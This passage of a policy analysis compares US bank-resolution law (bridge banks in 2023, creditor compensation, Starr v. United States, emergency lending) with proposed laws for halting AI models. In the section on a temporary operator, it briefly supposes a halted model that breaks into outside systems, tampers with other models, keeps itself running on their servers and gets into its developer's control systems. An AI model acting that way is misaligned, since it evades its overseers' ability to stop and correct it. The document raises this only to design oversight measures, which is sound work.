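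Acting first and reviewing afterwards, as in banking, suits a halt better than a seizure. A developer that wins can usually switch its model back on, whereas a court would struggle to reassemble a company that the FDIC had broken up. But the review needs to come soon, because 45 days is a long time for a company whose main product is offline. The law could let the developer go to court as soon as it received a provisional order and give the judge about a week to rule. The order would stay in force during that week, and the judge would lift it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The slower hearing at Commerce could then deal with the disputed test results.

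A judge ruling quickly might misunderstand the evidence and release a dangerous model. Requiring the judge to defer to the Secretary's reasonable technical judgments would reduce that risk, and an independent expert could help the judge follow the test results. The government could also ask for a short delay while it appealed.

Congress could also copy the protection for directors who consent, which Section 8 lacks. A board that agreed to suspend a profitable model might worry that its shareholders would sue. Protecting directors who agree in good faith would make a voluntary halt easier, and such a halt could begin before officials had finished writing an order. Title II does not allow a company that has consented to challenge the action in court, but the new law could let a developer do so, to stop officials from using the threat of an order to extract consent on weak evidence.

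## Bridge companies: keeping part of a seized firm running

Once a court or the company's own board has allowed a Title II seizure, the FDIC can use a temporary bridge company to keep the useful parts of the business open. An AI law could similarly have someone keep a developer's safer models running while a suspect one stays off.

### How a bridge company starts and ends

The FDIC can begin organizing a bridge company before it becomes receiver. It writes the charter and appoints the board under *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, and the company exists as soon as the FDIC issues the charter. The company is not a federal agency, and working for it does not make someone a federal employee.

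A bridge company can open with no capital. The FDIC can give it operating money from the Orderly Liquidation Fund or sell shares in it to investors. The bridge company can also borrow on its own. If nobody will lend to it without security, the FDIC can promise new lenders collateral or repayment ahead of other creditors. The FDIC can rank a new lender equal to or ahead of an existing lender with a claim on the same collateral only after a court hearing, where it must prove that the existing lender is still adequately protected.

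The FDIC chooses which assets and debts move to the bridge company, and it can move more later, but the total debts moved cannot exceed the total assets. Shareholders' claims always stay in the receivership, as do debts that count as regulatory capital.

For 90 days, most of the failed company's suppliers and other contract partners cannot cancel without the FDIC's consent. The FDIC can also enforce a contract even if its terms let the other side leave when the company fails. Derivatives have their own one-day rule. Insurance that protects directors and officers against lawsuits is exempt, so the insurer can cancel it, which caused trouble in 2023 under the older bank law.

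A bridge company lasts two years, and the FDIC can extend that by one year up to three times. It ends sooner if it merges with an ordinary company or if a buyer takes at least 80 percent of its shares. The FDIC can choose to end it after selling a majority of less than 80 percent, or after another company takes over nearly all its assets or debts. In a single-point-of-entry seizure, the failed parent's bondholders could become the bridge company's private owners by exchanging their bonds for shares. If none of this happens in time, the FDIC must start dissolving the bridge company.

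### The two bridge banks of March 2023

The FDIC has never set up a bridge company under Title II. The closest precedent came in March 2023, when it created bridge banks for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (Bovenzi, Sung and Unterberg, *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, 2023). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, helped charter them (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *More Good News for Depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, 2023). Under Title II, the FDIC would issue the charter itself.

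FDIC staff began preparing in earnest on Saturday 11 March, the day after Silicon Valley Bank closed. They thought they might need three bridge banks, each with at least five directors. They had planned to recruit outside directors and to give each chief executive candidate 24 hours to decide. Instead, they filled the boards with FDIC executives and started telephoning candidates on Sunday morning, using a standby pool of experienced bankers that the FDIC had been recruiting since about 2018. Two bridge banks opened on Monday.

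Silicon Valley Bridge Bank operated for two weeks before the FDIC agreed to sell it on 26 March (National Law Review, *Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Receivership and Sale*, 2023). The deposit figures below come from a study by FDIC staff, as reported in American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*.

| | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 10 March | 12 March |
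| Uninsured share of deposits | About 94% | 76% |
| Deposits lost, 7–17 March | More than half | More than half |
| Time as a bridge bank | Two weeks | One week |
| Buyer | First Citizens Bank | New York Community Bancorp, through a subsidiary |

AI Analytics' *SILICON VALLEY BANK Failed 2023*, a page built from FDIC data, lists the bank's deposits as $175 billion, a figure that probably predates the run. Losing more than half of that would have left less than $88 billion a week after the bank closed.

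The bridge banks did not cause all of these losses, because the count starts before either bank failed. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits on 9 March and roughly another quarter on other days, probably much of it after the bridge bank opened. Tim Mayopoulos, the bridge bank's chief executive, later told an advisory committee that withdrawals and new deposits did not roughly balance until the end of the first week, according to a transcript from the FDIC (2023).

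By then the government had guaranteed every deposit, so customers did not risk losing money by staying. The FDIC study, as quoted in Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*, suggests that some left because they did not know how or when the bridge banks would end. A company that needs an account for payroll may not want to depend on a bank that could have a different owner next week.

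Mayopoulos thought the bridge bank had succeeded, but he described many problems in running it that no deposit guarantee could solve. Other banks treated it as an unfamiliar counterparty, insisted on new contracts and often refused to complete transactions that the old bank had started. Some payroll processors would not deal with it until the FDIC intervened. On 14 March the FDIC (2023) wrote to suppliers that their contracts had moved to the bridge banks and that they were legally obliged to keep performing them. An FDIC official said the letter helped a great deal. But foreign institutions remained wary, and trouble with currency transactions lasted the full two weeks.

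The FDIC dismissed the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer but kept the other senior managers. Mayopoulos said he could not have opened the bank without them. Their insurance against lawsuits had ended with the old bank, and FDIC staff took some time to accept that the managers needed new coverage. Most employees received retention plans, but the senior managers did not, partly because the FDIC had not yet worked out who was to blame for the failure. Competitors were recruiting the bank's staff throughout, and by the end of the second week key people were accepting other jobs. Mayopoulos doubted that he could have kept the bank going much longer under those conditions.

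This is weak support for the five years that Title II allows a bridge company to exist. Staff and customers can still leave during that time.

### The FDIC's turn to weekend sales

Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, thinks bridge banks are generally a costly mistake. As acting chairman, he compared them to a "melting ice cube" in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025), because they lose depositors and value until someone buys what is left. He pointed out that the 2023 failures also forced the FDIC to use expensive Federal Reserve loans. The receiverships took on $273 billion of these loans, and a penalty charge of one percentage point cost about $1 billion. Bridge banks did not account for all of this, because the total includes lending to First Republic, a third failed bank that never had one.

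In April 2025 the FDIC (2025) stopped requiring large banks to build their failure plans around a bridge bank. It now wants information that would help it sell a bank over a weekend or, if that fails, run it briefly while looking for a buyer. Banks must show that they can quickly set up a virtual data room, a secure website where bidders inspect the books. The FDIC has replaced the computer model it uses to compare bids, cutting the work from days to hours. Hill planned a 2026 trial of approving private equity firms and other nonbank bidders before a bank fails, and wanted to loosen the rules on which banks may bid.

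Critics think the agency may be giving up too much to sell failed banks quickly. In American Banker's *FDIC resolution shift favors speed; critics warn of costs*, the law professor Michael Ohlrogge argues for selling a failed bank in parts. His research suggests that bidders pay more when they can choose the assets they want, which are often the healthy loans. Yet more than 90 percent of resolutions since the 2008 crisis have been whole-bank sales, which he suspects is partly due to an unstated wish to rescue uninsured depositors. Arthur Wilmarth, another law professor, warns that selling large failed banks to other banks concentrates the industry and could leave the buyer too big to fail.

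Hill is right that the 2023 bridge banks lost value, but they should be compared with the FDIC's other options that weekend. Mayopoulos, who had a stake in the answer, said the agency could not have got a reasonable price without two weeks to market the bank. Hill accepts that a weekend sale may be impossible and keeps a short bridge as the fallback. Title II resolutions would probably need that fallback more often, because few companies could buy a trillion-dollar financial group, especially over a weekend, and most of those that could would be very large themselves.

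### A temporary operator for AI models

Suppose officials halt a developer's newest model because it has been breaking into outside systems. Hospitals, companies and government agencies may still depend on the developer's older models, which officials have accepted as safe enough to leave in use. An AI bridge would put the older models under a temporary operator and stop all training and internal use of the newest one.

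The operator would need technical skill and must not stand to gain from the service's decline, which rules out most rival developers. A cloud company that already offers the same models to its own customers might be suitable. The operator would need at least five things that the developer normally keeps together.

| What must be separable | What the operator needs | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
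| Weights | Working copies of the accepted models, with the suspect model's weights locked away | Each extra copy is another one to steal |
| Computing contracts | Enough capacity to answer customers' requests | One contract may cover both training and customer service |
| Security staff | People who know how the developer protects its systems | The halted model needs guarding too, perhaps by the same team |
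| Customer data | Accounts, stored files and settings | Customers may have agreed to share these only with the developer |
| Cash | Money for wages, electricity and computing | Income from every model may go into one account |

Shared infrastructure is probably the hardest problem. Two models may run on the same machines, behind the same login system, with the same engineers holding the passwords. If the suspect model has been writing code for the developer, some of that code may be in the software that serves the accepted models. Unlike a bank's bad loans, which cannot alter its good ones, a suspect model with access to internal systems could tamper with the accepted models or use their servers to keep running. Legally separating the models would not prevent this. The operator would have to start the accepted models on clean machines, from copies that the suspect model could not have changed.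 Few operators could do this in a weekend unless the developer had rehearsed it.

A halted AI developer might keep its staff more easily than the banks did in 2023, because the company could remain valuable, whereas the bank employees' shares became worthless overnight. Researchers whose project had stopped might still take offers from rivals, and engineers might resent working for an outsider. The operator could at least avoid the FDIC's mistakes by arranging pay and legal protection for senior staff on the first day.

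Customers might leave too. A hospital that has to move its software to another supplier quickly could make mistakes and may not come back. Officials could reduce the kind of uncertainty that unsettled depositors in 2023 by naming the models that remain available, confirming that existing contracts still apply, and saying when they will review the order.

The developer could lose money even while its accepted models keep running. In a hypothetical case, those models earn $120 million a day and cost $60 million a day to run. The developer also owes $50 million a day for training computers that now stand idle, and $20 million a day for staff and security. It loses $10 million a day, or $450 million over a 45-day provisional order. A wealthy company could borrow that much, but a weaker one might need permission to rent out the idle computers or to postpone payment for them.

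If the idle computers cost nothing, the same developer would instead make $40 million a day, which it could spend on a successor to the halted model. Freezing this surplus would usually be a mistake, because some of the money has to pay for guarding the suspect weights and fixing the fault that led to the order. Officials can stop forbidden training more directly by monitoring how the developer uses its computers than by controlling its bank account.

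### Halting only one model

A temporary operator would be a large intrusion on a company that may be solvent and cooperative. The FRONTIER Act offers a much less disruptive option, because its emergency orders can apply to a single model or use. The developer could keep serving its other models with its own staff, contracts and bank accounts. Nobody would have to form a new company, persuade suppliers to recognize it or copy weights to another firm.

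Such an order can only be as narrow as the developer's systems allow. A halt limited to one model could spread to others if the developer could not separate their servers or accounts, just as the June 2026 order on foreign users became a worldwide outage. The bill's rule on derived models could also cover more models than officials intend. Developers often train small, cheap models on the answers of large ones, so suspending a large model might by default suspend the small one that a hospital uses. The Secretary would need to check for this before signing and exempt the small model if it lacked the dangerous ability.

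The AI Kill Switch Act's fallback to an earlier version of a system is for customers who rely on the suspect model itself. Switching could be quick, since the developer probably still has the old weights and customers' software may need few changes. The fallback would fail if the earlier version had the same flaw. That was a real possibility with the June jailbreak if, as Anthropic said, it also worked on other models. An older version may also perform worse, which matters for tasks like checking prescriptions. Developers could test for both problems in advance and keep enough computing capacity ready to run the old version.

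If a developer cooperates, an order limited to one model, with a tested fallback, would achieve nearly everything a bridge company could. A temporary operator is justified only when the developer cannot be trusted or cannot function. For example, its managers might be hiding copies of the suspect model, or the model might have got into the systems they use to control it. Lack of money is a weaker reason, because bankruptcy law already lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes.

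If Congress did create such a power, it should change how the arrangement ends. A bridge company usually ends in a sale because the old shareholders have lost their claim to the business. The owners of a halted AI developer would still own the company, so the operator should return the accepted models and delete its copies once the developer can safely run them again.

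## What creditors and shareholders are owed

Under the no-creditor-worse-off rule, a failed firm's creditors get at least what ordinary liquidation would have paid them, whether the FDIC uses a bridge company or a quick sale. Shareholders usually get nothing, because liquidation would have left nothing for them. A halted AI developer may be solvent, so the same comparison could require enormous compensation or none, depending on what one assumes about the model that officials stopped.

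### The no-creditor-worse-off rule

Section 5390 of title 12 of the U.S. Code limits the FDIC's liability to a creditor to what that creditor would have received if the company had gone through Chapter 7 bankruptcy instead of a Title II seizure. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets and distributes the money. If the FDIC treats creditors of equal rank differently, every creditor of that rank must receive at least the Chapter 7 amount.

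Creditors with collateral keep their claim to it. From what remains, the receiver pays its own expenses first and debts to the federal government second. Next come recent wages, up to $11,725 per employee before adjustment for inflation, and contributions to benefit plans. Ordinary creditors follow, then creditors who agreed to rank below them, then senior executives with unpaid salaries. Shareholders come last. Swiss officials departed from this order in 2023, when they wrote off some of Credit Suisse's bonds but not its shares.

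The hypothetical financial group used earlier to explain Title II illustrates the rule. Its subsidiaries hold $880 billion of assets and owe outsiders $800 billion, and the parent company owes $100 billion to creditors of equal rank. Suppose further losses after the seizure leave $60 billion for the parent's creditors. The FDIC uses $20 billion to pay in full the creditors whose cooperation the bridge company needs. The other creditors share the remaining $40 billion against claims of $80 billion, so a bondholder owed $10 million gets $5 million.

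Someone must estimate what the bondholder would have received under Chapter 7. A trustee selling the subsidiaries' assets during a panic would have had to accept a discount, and the subsidiaries' own creditors would have been paid first. Legal costs aside, the top-up depends heavily on the size of that discount.

| Discount in a forced sale | Left for the parent's creditors ($ billion) | Chapter 7 payment on a $10 million claim ($ million) | Top-up owed ($ million) |
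|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.4 | 6.24 | 1.24 |
| 3% | 53.6 | 5.36 | 0.36 |
| 4% | 44.8 | 4.48 | 0 |

Each percentage point changes the Chapter 7 payment by $880,000, because the group has so much debt that a small change in its asset value makes a large difference to the parent's creditors. Two competent appraisers could easily disagree by two points about a sale that never happened. If the 2 percent estimate is right, the top-ups on all $80 billion of claims come to about $10 billion.

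### Why creditors distrust the estimate

As receiver, the FDIC estimates what creditors would have received in a bankruptcy liquidation, and a low estimate reduces what the receivership must pay them. Officials who justified a seizure by saying that bankruptcy would be a disaster are also unlikely to conclude that it would have paid creditors well.

Creditors may also think Chapter 7 is the wrong comparison, because a large company would often try to reorganize in bankruptcy and keep operating, which can preserve more value than selling everything. The law does not let creditors use the value from a reorganization as the comparison, even when it would be higher.

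The U.S. Treasury recommended in 2018 that a bankruptcy court decide creditors' claims, with the FDIC free to argue its side. This would remove the conflict of interest, although a judge would still have to guess what the assets would have sold for.

Bondholders who receive the minimum can still complain of unequal treatment. If all creditors in the example had shared the $60 billion in proportion to their claims, each would have received 60 cents on the dollar. The bondholders got 50 cents, and if the 4 percent discount is right, the FDIC owes them nothing more. The FDIC could reply that the bridge company would have been worth only $45 billion without the favoured creditors' cooperation, so the bondholders still got more than they would have otherwise. That is plausible if the favoured creditor is a firm that processes payroll, but harder to check if it is a large lender with government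 connections.

Title II lets the FDIC treat similar creditors differently when it determines that doing so is necessary to preserve the value of the assets, limit losses or keep essential operations going. With the Treasury Secretary's approval, the agency can also pay selected creditors extra to reduce the receivership's losses. No creditor can receive more than the full value of its claim, but the FDIC need not offer other creditors the same deal. The Treasury wanted to limit special treatment to suppliers of vital services, roughly as bankruptcy law does. That limit seems right because it would keep the most useful exception and give lenders a clearer idea of what they could lose.

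### *Starr v. United States*

The AIG rescue led to a lawsuit over a similar question about what shareholders had lost compared with a bankruptcy that never happened. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011 over the stake in AIG that the government took in return for its September 2008 loan. Maurice Greenberg, AIG's chief executive until 2005, controlled Starr. More than 274,000 other shareholders joined the case, according to Chief Judge Prost's 2017 appeals court opinion in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*.

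Starr's main claim was that the government had committed an illegal exaction, which means obtaining money or property without legal authority. The remedy is normally to return it. Starr also argued that, if the law did authorize the acquisition, it was a taking that required compensation.

Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims held a 37-day trial and ruled in June 2015 that the acquisition was an illegal exaction. Section 13(3) let a Federal Reserve Bank charge interest on an emergency loan, but he found nothing in federal law that let it take over a private company. The government argued that AIG's board had accepted the terms voluntarily, but Wheeler found that the government's bargaining position was strong enough to force AIG to accept whatever terms it proposed.

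A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, criticizes this reading of the statute as too narrow. The Federal Reserve Act also gives Reserve Banks "incidental powers" needed for banking, and other courts have read the same words in another banking law to cover whatever is convenient or useful. A lender to a badly managed company might reasonably want voting control to make sure it is repaid.

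Wheeler nevertheless awarded the shareholders nothing. The government had received $22.7 billion from selling the shares, but he held that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt, and its shares would probably have been worthless. One of the government's experts reached that conclusion from a study of large bankruptcies, according to Compass Lexecon (2015), a consultancy that worked with those experts.

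Starr wanted to value the shares at $3.31, their closing price on 24 September 2008. *Judge Wheeler* (2015), a finance blog post, quotes the judge's objection that the government's own loan was propping up that price. At that price, the government would have been paying for value it had created.

The government had therefore broken the law and kept the proceeds, which Wheeler himself called a "troubling feature" of the outcome. According to the Election Law Blog, the zero award made perfect sense as a remedy. The Harvard Law Review comment expressed more doubt because of *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, which the Supreme Court decided a week after Wheeler's ruling. That case concerned farm rules that made raisin handlers set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court based compensation on the raisins' market value and refused to reduce it to account for the program's support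 of raisin prices.

Starr could have cited *Horne* to argue that it only had to prove AIG's market price. But the raisin handlers in that case had a crop to sell with or without the government program, while AIG's shareholders probably had nothing to sell without the government's loan. Wheeler's award was a fair measure of their loss. Its weakness is that an agency that exceeds its powers while rescuing a nearly worthless company owes no damages.

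In May 2017 the appeals court vacated the finding of illegality without deciding whether the government could lawfully take the stake. It held that Starr, an AIG shareholder, lacked standing because the claim belonged to AIG. When a company issues new shares too cheaply, the loss falls on the company, and existing shareholders lose only through their ownership of it. Shareholders can sometimes sue directly when a controlling shareholder enriches itself at the minority's expense, but the court held that the government was not a controlling shareholder because a lender's bargaining power is not the same as control over a company's affairs.

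AIG could have brought the claim itself, but its board refused. Starr also tried to sue on AIG's behalf, but Wheeler dismissed those claims in 2013 because the board had refused to sue. In March 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* complained that the lower courts had let the government unlawfully deprive shareholders of ownership and control, as long as it did not seize the shares themselves. That overstates the ruling, since AIG still had a right to sue. The objection would have more force if a company's board still depended on the officials it would have to sue, but by the end of 2012 the government had sold all the common stock it had received in exchange for its stake.

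A halted AI developer's investors would face the same obstacle. If the order cut the value of their shares, the claim for that loss would ordinarily belong to the developer. If the board accepted the halt to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, the investors could be left without a case.

### When a restriction requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". If officials physically take land or goods, they almost always have to pay. Owners who keep their property but lose some freedom to use it have a much weaker claim to compensation.

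In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a historic-preservation law that stopped a railroad company from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Court considered how much the owner had lost, how far the law upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. Courts still apply this test to most restrictions on property, and owners usually lose.

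Owners have an especially weak claim to compensation when the government stops a dangerous or harmful use of their property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court refused compensation to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), it let Los Angeles close a brickyard in a residential area, although the owner said this cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000. On this view, nobody has a right to use property in a way that injures others, so the government takes nothing from owners by forbidding it.

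The Court limited that argument in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). A rule that removes all economic use of land requires compensation unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. Legislators cannot avoid paying merely by calling the use harmful. But the Court added that owners of goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking.

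A developer halted under the FRONTIER Act would probably struggle to win compensation, because it would keep its model's weights, the order would be temporary, and the order's stated purpose would be to prevent mass deaths or enormous damage. AI developers also know that governments are considering such controls, so they would find it harder to claim that a halt was unforeseeable.

The developer's case for compensation would be stronger if officials renewed the order for years and the company had nothing else to sell. It would be much stronger if the government copied the weights and used the model itself. *Horne* makes physical seizure without compensation much harder to defend, and the Court's opinion treated patents, which are intangible like weights, as property the government must pay for.

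Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill has no compensation clause, but the developer could probably still sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, as Starr did.

An unlawful halt could leave the developer worse off than a lawful one. Takings law generally covers authorized government actions. Illegal-exaction claims usually concern money paid to the government, and a halt brings the government no money. A developer might therefore persuade a court to lift an unauthorized order and still receive no compensation for the weeks its model was offline.

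### Three values for one AI developer

When a bank fails, its creditors argue about how much it would have raised in a forced sale. Estimates can vary widely, but nobody thinks they should match the bank's value in good times. If officials halt a healthy AI developer's model, the company's value without the order could be almost any amount, because it depends on whether the company could lawfully have kept using the model.

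Suppose investors value a developer at $400 billion, with $150 billion for its older models and other assets and $250 billion for its newest model. The Commerce Secretary then halts the new model. Investors think it has a 60 percent chance of eventually returning at full value, so the company is now worth $150 billion plus 60 percent of $250 billion, or $300 billion.

The loss could be measured against the market value the day before the order. This assumes that the developer could have sold the model freely, and puts the loss at $100 billion.

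But perhaps the developer could lawfully have sold the model only after fixing the fault that prompted the order. Suppose the repair would have cost $20 billion, including lost sales, and had an 80 percent chance of success. The company would then have been worth $330 billion ($150 billion plus 80 percent of $250 billion, minus $20 billion), so the order cost investors $30 billion.

If nobody could ever have used the model lawfully, the company would have been worth only $150 billion even without the order. It is worth more than that now only because investors still hope the model will return. On this assumption, the order took nothing from them.

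| Assumption about the halted model | Value without the order ($ billion) | Value after the order ($ billion) | Loss caused by the order ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer could have sold it freely | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| The developer had to repair it first | 330 | 300 | 30 |
| Nobody could have used it lawfully | 150 | 300 | 0 |

The figures are invented, but real ones would have the same problem. Better accounting could narrow the estimate of the repair cost, but it could not show which of the three assumptions is right, because that is the same question about danger that led to the order. An official who had to calculate compensation before acting would have to settle that question both to issue the order and to set the amount.

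Under Wheeler's test in the AIG case, the loss is measured against what the property would have been worth if the government had done nothing. The government would therefore owe less for stopping a more dangerous model, because if the model had kept running and caused a disaster, lawsuits might have bankrupted the developer. If there was a 10 percent chance of a disaster that left the shares worthless, the $400 billion starting value would fall to $360 billion, and the loss would fall from $100 billion to $60 billion.

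### Whether a halt law should pay investors

A developer that expects compensation has less reason to fight an order, hide copies of a model or avoid tests that might reveal a problem. Compensation would therefore partly answer Maldonado's concern that halts discourage companies from looking for weaknesses. It would also make officials consider the cost of an order before signing it. It is unfair for one company's investors to bear the whole cost of a precaution that benefits everyone but later proves unnecessary.

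Compensation can make a reckless investment profitable. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and has a 40 percent chance of being safe enough to sell, which would bring in $20 billion. Otherwise officials halt it permanently and it brings in nothing. The expected return is $8 billion, less than the cost, so a sensible investor stays away. If the government refunds the training cost after a halt, the expected return rises to $14 billion, and investors will fund a model that they expect officials to stop.

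A large potential bill could also make officials hesitate when delay is most dangerous. In 2008, Paulson was reluctant to be associated with another bailout. A Commerce Secretary might be similarly reluctant to explain a $100 billion payment to one of the country's richest companies, particularly if the order worked and no disaster occurred to justify the payment.

These arguments support paying compensation only for unjustified orders, and paying much less than the fall in the company's value. Under Title II, when the FDIC repudiates a contract, the other party can generally recover its direct losses but not the profits it hoped to make. A halt law could set a similar limit by covering documented costs, such as wages and rent for staff and computers left idle by the order. The developer in the bridge-company example owed $50 million a day for idle training computers, or $2.25 billion over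 a 45-day provisional order. That is enough to make a Secretary careful, but far less than the $100 billion loss in the example above.

The law would have to define an unjustified order carefully. Paying compensation whenever a provisional order lapsed would discourage a Secretary from using such orders to avoid ordinary court review, but it would also give the Secretary a reason to issue a weak final order instead of letting the provisional one lapse. It would be better for a court to decide whether the evidence available on the day of the order adequately supported it. The government would then owe nothing for a precaution that was reasonable at the time, even if later tests showed the model was safe.

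Congress could make other large AI developers contribute to these payments, much as Title II charges large financial companies when a failed firm cannot repay the Treasury. Rivals are likely to gain customers during a halt, so they could afford to contribute, and taxpayers would not have to pay. But the Commerce Department would have less reason to be careful, because neither its own budget nor public money would be at stake. Charging the department part of each payment would restore some of that incentive, provided the amount was too small to discourage it from acting in a real emergency.

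## March 2023: lending to an industry and rescuing one bank's depositors

The AIG loan behind the Starr lawsuit went to a single company. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from making such loans but still let it lend to a whole market in an emergency. Congress limited the systemic risk exception, by contrast, to individual banks that have already failed. Officials used both powers on Sunday 12 March 2023. The results help in deciding whether a halt law should apply to one AI developer or to all of them.

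### Section 13(3) before and after 2010

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in July 1932. According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the Reserve Banks made 123 loans under it over the next four years, totaling $1.5 million. The Reserve Banks did not use it again to lend to firms outside banking until the 2007–2009 crisis, when the Federal Reserve created six programs for whole markets and gave tailored help to particular firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020).

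The old law let the Federal Reserve lend to any person or company if four conditions held. Circumstances had to be unusual and exigent, at least five members of the Board had to vote in favour, the borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit from other banks, and the loan had to be secured to the lending Reserve Bank's satisfaction. Dodd-Frank kept these conditions and added others, which appear in the Federal Reserve's published text of the section:

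- Only participants in a program with "broad-based eligibility" can borrow.
- A program cannot exist to help a single company avoid bankruptcy or to take assets off its books.
- Insolvent firms cannot borrow.
- The Treasury Secretary must approve each program in advance.
- The Federal Reserve must report to two congressional committees within seven days of authorizing assistance, then every 30 days while loans are outstanding.

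The first report must name the borrowers and set out the terms of their loans. If the Federal Reserve's chairman asks for confidentiality, only the committees' leaders see the names.

### What counts as broad-based

The Federal Reserve's draft rule, published for comment in December 2013, largely repeated the statute. Several commenters noticed that officials might get around the words "a single and specific company" by putting two failing firms into the same program. The Federal Reserve (2015) closed that gap in its final rule. Under that rule, a program is broad-based only if it is designed to provide cash to an identifiable market or sector, is not designed to help one or more specific companies avoid bankruptcy, and has at least five eligible firms.

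| Program | Is it broad-based? |
|---|---|
| Loans to Bear Stearns and AIG only | No. Two firms are too few, and the purpose is to rescue them |
| Loans to six named companies close to bankruptcy | No. Six firms are enough, but the purpose is still to rescue them |
| Loans to all the dealers that trade directly with the Federal Reserve, to support the market in government bonds | Yes, even if some of them are under strain |

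The second condition is the most restrictive, but it depends on what officials intend. They could open a program to every dealer on the day one large dealer was running out of cash, and say its purpose was to support the market. The ban on lending to insolvent firms would then be the main remaining obstacle. Under the Federal Reserve's *Availability and terms of credit* (2022), a firm is insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts over the past 90 days, or if the Federal Reserve otherwise decides that it is. The Federal Reserve may rely on a written statement from the firm's chief executive on the first two points. If the executive lied about something important, the whole loan falls due at once.

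The rule also requires a penalty rate, meaning an interest rate above what the market charges in normal times, so that firms stop borrowing when the emergency passes. A program must stop making new loans after a year unless five Board members and the Treasury Secretary renew it. The Board must review each program at least every six months and end it promptly if conditions no longer justify it.

### The 2020 programs

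The Federal Reserve used section 13(3) on a much larger scale when COVID-19 closed much of the economy in March 2020. Its programs supported borrowing by large companies, mid-sized businesses and local governments as well as financial firms. The CARES Act, a relief law passed that month, made at least $454 billion available to back such lending through the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury fund from the 1930s.

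Congress closed the programs that relied on this money through the Consolidated Appropriations Act, passed that December. The act took back most of the unused funds, barred the programs from making new loans from around the end of the year, and restricted the Treasury from using the fund to restart them. Section 13(3) gave Congress no vote on renewing the programs, but Congress could withdraw the money that protected the Federal Reserve from losses.

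### The least-cost rule and its exception

During the banking crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let troubled banks stay open, and many lost more money. In 1991 Congress required the FDIC to resolve failed banks in whatever way cost its insurance fund least. The agency must compare the cost of each option in present-value terms and document its assumptions. It cannot protect uninsured depositors if that would increase the fund's losses.

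A hypothetical bank owes $60 billion to insured depositors and $40 billion to uninsured ones. It has no other creditors, and its assets will sell for $90 billion, so each dollar of deposits is worth 90 cents. The FDIC pays the insured depositors in full, takes over their claims, recovers $54 billion, and loses $6 billion. The uninsured depositors lose $4 billion. Protecting everyone would cost the FDIC $10 billion, so the least-cost rule forbids it. But if a buyer would pay an extra $5 billion to get the bank with all its customers, protecting everyone would cost the FDIC $5 billion, which is less than $6 billion, and the rule would require it.

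The systemic risk exception lets the FDIC spend the $10 billion anyway if the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards and the Treasury Secretary approve. The Congressional Research Service lists five uses of the exception in 2008 and 2009.

| Use | What officials approved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | Partial guarantee of $312 billion of assets, so that Citigroup would buy the bank | Wells Fargo bought it without FDIC help |
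| Citigroup | Partial guarantee of $306 billion of assets | It never paid out, and the government received stock and warrants |
| Bank of America | Partial guarantee of $118 billion of assets | The bank paid a fee to cancel it before it was final |
| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | Guarantees of new bank debt and of large accounts used mainly by businesses | The accounts part lost money, but fees on the debt part more than covered the loss |
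| Legacy loans | Partial guarantees for buyers of banks' old loans | It stayed a pilot |

Officials approved help for Bank of America before investors had lost confidence in it, and any bank could join the liquidity program. Both measures went far beyond a rule about how to close a failed bank. In 2010, Congress limited the exception to banks in receivership and created a separate authority for guaranteeing the debts of open banks, which the FDIC cannot use until Congress passes a joint resolution. One commenter wanted the same requirement for the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, but the Federal Reserve replied that Congress had chosen other safeguards for section 13(3).

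By 2023, the law let the Federal Reserve and the Treasury lend to a whole industry without asking Congress, but not rescue a single firm. The FDIC could protect all the depositors of one failed bank, but it needed a vote in Congress to guarantee a whole industry's debts.

### The decisions of 12 March 2023

California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday. The timetable below comes from the April 2023 review by GAO, Congress's auditor.

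| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 March, evening | Leaders of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve begin informal talks about whether the failure could spread |
| Friday 10 March, 11:15 a.m. | California closes Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC moves the insured deposits to a temporary bank and lists 24 possible bidders |
| Friday, late afternoon | The Federal Reserve tells the FDIC that Signature Bank's account is overdrawn |
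| Saturday 11 March | Staff begin work on recommending the exception. The FDIC starts marketing Silicon Valley Bank at 8:15 p.m. |
| Sunday 12 March, 10:30 a.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen says on television that she is not considering a bailout of the banks' owners |
| 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board meets and approves a recommendation |
| 5:00–5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves its own |
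| 5:56 p.m. | Yellen approves the exception for both banks |
| 6:15 p.m. | The agencies announce the decision and the new lending program |
| Monday 13 March | Both banks open as bridge banks, and the Treasury notifies Congress |

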